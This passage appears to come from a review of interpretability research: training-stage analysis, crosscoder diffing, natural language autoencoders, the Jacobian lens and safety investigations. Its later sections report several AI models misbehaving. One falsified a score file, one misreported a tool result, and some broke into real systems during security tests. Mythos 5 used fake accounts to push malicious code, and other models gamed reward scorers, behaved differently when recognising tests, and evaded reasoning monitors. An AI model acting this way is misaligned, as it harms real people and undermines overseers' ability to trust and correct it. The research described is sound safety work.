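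He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found such a lag in Pythia. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher score than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers combined the same activations with the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

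Researchers who dated the learning of grammatical number by the model's answers would have put it too late. Relying on the probe could put it too early, if the model didn't yet use the information. Swapping readouts is not fully reliable either. The final readout raised Pythia-1B's accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 56.6% after the researchers rotated that readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

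### Repeating the run with other seeds

Patterns in the checkpoints from one training run could be an accident of its random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained more Pythia models for *PolyPythias*, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Across seeds, models of every size stopped answering test questions at random around step 1,000, and probes for grammar and meaning began to improve at about the same time. If a general ability appears at a certain point in one small Pythia run, researchers can reasonably expect it to appear at a similar point in the others.

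Models that went through the same stages could still disagree on many individual questions. The researchers measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

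Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in their loss during training. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, so it would be risky to assume that bigger models are equally consistent. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches, so the study can't separate their effects.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers use crosscoders and probes to look for particular features or information, whereas the local learning coefficient summarises all the weights in one number. They look for changes in this number during training. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different sets of weights give the same predictions.

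The definition in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) starts with weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε gets very small,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor in some cases. The constant c doesn't matter here, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

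| Loss | Weights with a loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| ½(w1 + w2 − 1)² | A strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 |
| w1⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area, but the strip in the second row only to a tenth. A lower λ means the weights can vary more without raising the loss much. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. It is lower when the weights can move in some directions without changing the model's predictions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in this theory a "simpler" solution is one with a lower λ, even if it has just as many weights.

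Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network, so researchers estimate λ by using noisy gradient steps to sample weights around a checkpoint. They then plot the estimate over training and look for points where its trend changes.

Hoogland and colleagues used such plots to divide the training of a small language model into five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarises. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, some with gaps. Next it formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, then induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. For example, if "Batkin" followed "Michael" earlier, an induction head makes "Batkin" more likely after the next "Michael". The researchers could not work out what mainly changed in the fifth stage. The coefficient can therefore help researchers notice a change they were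 not looking for, but they need other methods to explain it.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events only after training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. *Math for AI safety* adds that most work tracking these changes has used fairly small networks, though related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to systems trained by reward, and predicts that they move in stages from simple behaviour that earns little reward to complex behaviour that earns more.

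The coefficient can't always distinguish between training histories. In the first example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) lie in the same valley and both have λ = 1/2, although they came from different starting points and give different outputs for the input (1, 0).

### Why timing does not establish cause

Two changes that happen together in training may have a common cause or be unrelated. In Pythia, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, ended at step 1,430, so it may have set the timing.

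He and colleagues tested this by training models with 31 million weights. Halving the warmup did not change when the readout's features typically peaked. Changing the learning rate of the readout alone did:

| Learning rate of the readout | Typical peak of its features |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the normal rate | Step 128 |
| Normal | Step 64 |
| Four times the normal rate | Step 32 |

When the readout learned faster, what the models had learned also showed up in their outputs sooner, but the final losses of all the runs differed by at most 0.06. A setting that barely affects the final loss can therefore, by itself, make an ability appear earlier in one model than in another. The researchers trained only one model per setting, and each shift in the table is just one interval between checkpoints. The readout also held about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B,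 so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

The models that van der Wal and colleagues studied began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and developed a strong preference for male words at about the same time. The checkpoints don't show whether learning the grammar produced the bias or whether both appeared when the readout became good enough to express them.

A well-known example is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Induction heads form at about the same time as this ability, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that they play a major role in it. A direct test is to discourage the model from learning to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that does this by ignoring the loss on any token the model could predict by copying what followed the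 same pair of tokens earlier. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

If a model trained this way still learns tasks from its prompt, those tasks don't require strong copying. If it doesn't learn them, the result is harder to interpret, because the model has also lost almost a third of its training signal. The main comparison used one seed per condition, so it would also need to be repeated with more seeds.

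To determine when a circuit formed, researchers must also decide what counts as the same circuit at two checkpoints. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field still lacks a clear account of where one circuit ends and another begins, and that this is the hard part of explaining how gradient descent produces circuits. Researchers who draw the boundaries differently could give different dates for the same circuit even if they agree on every measurement.

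### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Few developers publish checkpoints from the whole of training, but many release a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Comparing the internals of the two is called model diffing. One way to do it is to train a crosscoder on both models and compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

relative length = length in fine-tuned model / (length in base model + length in fine-tuned model).

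A value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed the feature, a value near 0.5 suggests that both models have it, and a value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning created it.

However, the crosscoder can report differences that don't exist. For each feature, its sparsity penalty is a weight λ times the feature's strength times the sum of the feature's two lengths. As in a sparse autoencoder, this penalty makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose λ is 0.4, and a feature contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's. The penalty lowers each estimate by λ/2, or 0.2, leaving 0.8 and 0. The relative length is then 1, so the feature looks new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

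The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. A shared feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two features that are always active together, one for each model, incur the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The crosscoder may therefore make it look as if fine-tuning removed one feature and created another when nothing changed. Limiting the number of active features instead of using this penalty would favour the single shared feature. An investigator can also check a supposedly new feature by looking for its direction in the base model's activations.

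Shone and Dunlap avoided these problems by comparing neurons directly. Some of their test models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. They found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had already acquired in pretraining. A search for new features could therefore miss a new behaviour that the model produces by using old features differently. The "unlearning" methods whose effects carried over most widely used a mechanism that resembled a backdoor.

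Even an accurate comparison doesn't show which data caused a change. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights in the first example from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The developers could have kept the original training example and added the input (1, 0) with target 0.8. Adding (0, 1) with target 0.2 instead would have produced the same weights.

### Inferring the training data from the weights

The weights may still reveal some general properties of the data. Salama, Kahana and colleagues, in *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, try to infer how many examples a model was fine-tuned on. In July 2026, a team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison reported a method for estimating how much of the data came from each category.

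This method, which Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) call *WARP*, needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and labelled samples from the source of the fine-tuning data. It has three steps:

1. Create 15 "pseudo-checkpoints" by blending the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions.
2. At each one, calculate how strongly each sample would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, and average the results by category.
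3. Convert these averages into estimated shares of the training data.

The score in the second step is

score = (−g · v) / ‖v‖,

where g is the sample's gradient and v is the direction from the pseudo-checkpoint to the fine-tuned weights. If v is (3, 4), a sample that pushes the weights by (3, 4) scores 5, and one that pushes them by (4, −3) scores 0. Categories with high scores probably made up more of the training data. The third step can use a fixed formula or a small network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

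The researchers tested the method on BERT and GPT-2 small, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 examples at a time from one of four datasets. Each dataset had between three and ten categories, such as news topics or review ratings, and the researchers tried 40 mixtures of categories per dataset. The table shows the average error in a category's estimated share, in percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
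|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Assuming equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| *WARP* with a fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| *WARP* with a trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| *WARP* with a trained network and real checkpoints | 7.4 | 12.1 |

Membership inference is a way of guessing whether a model trained on a particular example, in this case from how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on that example. *WARP* did better on average, but for each model, membership inference was more accurate on two of the four datasets. For GPT-2 small on the ten-category dataset, *WARP*'s lowest error was 6.3 points, only slightly better than the 6.9 points from assuming that every category had an equal share.

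The pseudo-checkpoints worked better than real ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training paths are noisier, which makes the pattern harder for the small network to learn. The blended weights help estimate the mixture, but they don't show what happened during training.

The test was also easier than working out how a modern language model was trained. The investigator has to know the categories in advance and be able to sample from the same source, and the more accurate version needs other models fine-tuned on known mixtures. The categories were the labels in classification datasets. Their proportions may be unusually easy to detect, because a classifier trained mostly on sports stories tends to predict "sports" more often. The researchers have not tested the method on large models trained in several stages, and it doesn't estimate the order of the data or settings such as the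 learning rate.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) tries to find suitable texts rather than proportions. It searches a public collection for texts whose combined gradients point from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts. The selected texts can substitute for the training data, but they may not be the ones the developers used, just as the example with input (2, 2) and target 2 leads to the same weights as the original.

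## Investigating unwanted behaviour in current models

The company that trained a model is in the best position to explain the model's unwanted behaviour, because it has the data, checkpoints and logs, and can afford experiments that outsiders can't.

Unwanted behaviour is difficult to trace in long tasks, because a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it does anything wrong, and an attribution graph explains only one token. Laboratories have therefore started to use coarser tools, which show what a model represents at some point in a transcript but not the connections that produced that representation. Anthropic published two of these tools in 2026.

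### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training minimises the average of

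‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original list, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer produces separate words, which gradients can't pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction.

The researchers report the share of variance explained. They calculate it by dividing the average squared error by the activations' average squared distance from their mean, then subtracting the result from 1. If the error is 0.15 and the distance is 0.5, the share is 0.7. Their finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text loses 20% to 40% of the variation.

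This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. In early trials without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. With it, the researchers could paraphrase the descriptions, shuffle their paragraphs or translate them into French with only a small loss of accuracy, which is good evidence against a code. But the verbalizer also first learned how to describe a model's thoughts from these summaries, and the researchers did not carefully study the biases this may have introduced.

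### From a strange answer to faulty training data

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne, so the word does not seem to have been the trigger. They examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

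The model seemed to treat the user as if they were really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that its training data included foreign-language conversations in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Training on such pairs would teach a model to detect faint signs of the user's native language. The researchers later found such pairs.

This investigation traced a behaviour to a likely cause in training, but didn't identify the circuit connecting them. Finding the pairs makes the explanation convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the habit came from them, which retraining the model without them would reveal.

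In another case, the descriptions led researchers to a mechanism. The model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been deception. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. To test whether the model had relied on its own answer, they used a slower method, building an attribution graph, and found that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

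### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. One description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. An investigator can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but has nothing similar to read when checking a claim about the model's reasoning.

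One way to test such claims is to edit them. When the model wrote the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked cleanly only about half the time.

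A second edit is better evidence because it did not contain the answer it was meant to produce. The researchers asked the model for an odd number while the system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers much more likely. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

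The main use so far is to detect when a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them indicated this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The rate is useful for comparisons, but it isn't the probability that the model recognised a test. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model said it suspected a test, because the 50 tokens sampled from several thousand usually missed the remark.

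In a harder trial, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. The model exploited supposed flaws in the systems that score answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Agents with the autoencoder found the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

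This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The verbalizer was also a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights held knowledge of the invented study, and it may have drawn some of its output from that knowledge instead of from the activation. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, did well without the autoencoder. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they mostly searched a later stage, where they assumed the problem came from.

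Even a perfectly accurate description of an activation would not include the network's connections, so an autoencoder could describe networks A and B from the earlier example identically, although their outputs differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, or whether the verbalizer added its own inferences.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Training it for a Gemma model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. It writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators have to choose which tokens to examine and may miss the important ones.

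### An internal workspace

Anthropic's second tool gives single words instead of paragraphs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each number in the final layer changes when an activation in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer. They then calculate

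word scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h)),

where h is the activation, norm rescales the result, and W is the model's own final matrix. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. Suppose a small increase in an activation raises the score for "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and does nothing in the rest. The lens then uses an effect of 1 everywhere. If the effect were +2 in half the contexts and −2 in the others, the average would be 0 and the lens would miss the effect, even though the activation changes the score in every context.

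On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout includes "spider" partway through the layers. To find out whether the model uses this, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap on a passage in Spanish, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), affected some tasks and not others:

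| Task | Original response | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The researchers use the term "workspace" for the representations that the lens finds, after a neuroscience theory in which a small shared store makes information available to many parts of the brain. Claude's workspace holds a few dozen concepts at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in activations. When the researchers swapped only the part of a concept's representation that lay in the workspace, about 6–7% of it, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. A swap of the same size in the other 93% or so did this in only 5%. Emptying the workspace reduced multi-step reasoning to almost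 nothing but left the model fluent.

These tests show that the lens can find real intermediate steps, much like the "Texas" features in the Dallas example. They don't show which components computed "spider" or how later components used it to produce 8. The lens also misses anything the model does without the workspace, such as continuing a Spanish passage, and covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An improved version that Anthropic described in October 2026 fits separate matrices to different groups of activations, largely to discard the noisy ones, and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

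A one-word readout can be ambiguous too. During tests before its release, Opus 4.6 edited a score file to make a system look better than it was. The readout showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model wanted the fake data to look plausible. That interpretation fits the behaviour, but "manipulation" on its own can also mean ordinary data processing.

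Interventions make such readings more convincing. In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone, and the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore probably depended in part on recognising the test. This is not certain, because the suppression, like other ablations, may have put the network into an unnatural state.

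The workspace study also traced how one training choice affected behaviour. The researchers trained a model only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, not on how to do the task. Afterwards, the model was less often dishonest in uninterrupted tasks, and "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. These experiments link a known change in training to a change inside the model, and that internal change to behaviour. The researchers could trace this because they made the training change themselves and knew what to look for, whereas an investigation of an incident has to start from the behaviour.

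### Security tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs.

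Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, although this result depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by others. The independent evaluator METR agreed to investigate separately. Anthropic gave it access to other transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.

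A model that breaks into a company's server may have made a factual mistake, taking the server for part of a simulation, or it may have represented the server as real and carried on, which is much worse. The commands may be identical in both cases, so a log of them can't establish which failure occurred. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. Descriptions of activations could help, especially around the point where the model first encountered evidence that the system was real. Rerunning the task without that evidence would show whether it affected the decision.

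Anthropic's diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) combines a security failure with two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had reported both tendencies in earlier models. These labels are useful for predicting what a model might do next, but they describe behaviour without identifying the examples or rewards that produced it, which a developer would need to change.

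In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

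All 43 runs used the same trained model. Its training may explain why about a fifth of them went wrong, but not why those particular nine did. That depends on what happened during each run, including random word choices, so an investigator would have to find where the bad runs diverged from the others.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or newer models may recognise tests more often, and good behaviour in a test is consistent with both explanations. Suppressing the representations of being tested, as in the blackmail experiment, would help to distinguish between them. If the newer models still behaved well, that would strengthen the case for improved training, but it would not show which change in training was responsible.

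### Why two laboratories changed priorities

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks. One reason for the change is that current models are capable enough for researchers to study many of these problems directly. The team also advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

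Its leader, Neel Nanda, supports this with an example from another laboratory. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he points out that when Anthropic studied whether Claude Sonnet recognised when it was being tested, simply adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The poor results Nanda's team had with sparse autoencoders earlier in 2025 also support this view.

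Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how they interact. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

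One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors of their written reasoning, although mostly when researchers told them to try. The other reason is that the incidents have created demand for explanations within weeks or months.

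Some researchers think the change is a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that simpler methods avoid, so if both compete on the same tasks, the research that survives will be whatever performs best, whether or not it explains anything. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail both as practical tools and as explanations, since they can invent thoughts and nobody can trace a description to its source in the activation. The criticism of them as explanations is right, but calling them a practical failure is too harsh, because they did help to find the faulty translations.

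A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, especially not by considering only plans that would work within ten years. This is a fair warning against judging all research by its immediate use, but a weaker argument for this particular research, because many theories with no foreseeable use never became useful.

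*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes a more specific case for continuing. It acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, such as showing that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour without making the model perform worse. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and the essay proposes measuring progress by the strictest test the methods can pass. It notes that this creates an incentive problem, because stricter tests make results look worse. Detailed accounts of networks still attract commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

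The Russian answers support the pragmatic approach. A rough description of the model's activations was enough to suggest the fault, and the faulty examples were easy to recognise once someone thought to look for them. A willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task is probably harder to trace, because the examples or rewards behind it may not look unusual. A full account of the circuit behind this behaviour might show what to look for in the training data, but nobody can yet produce one for a leading model.
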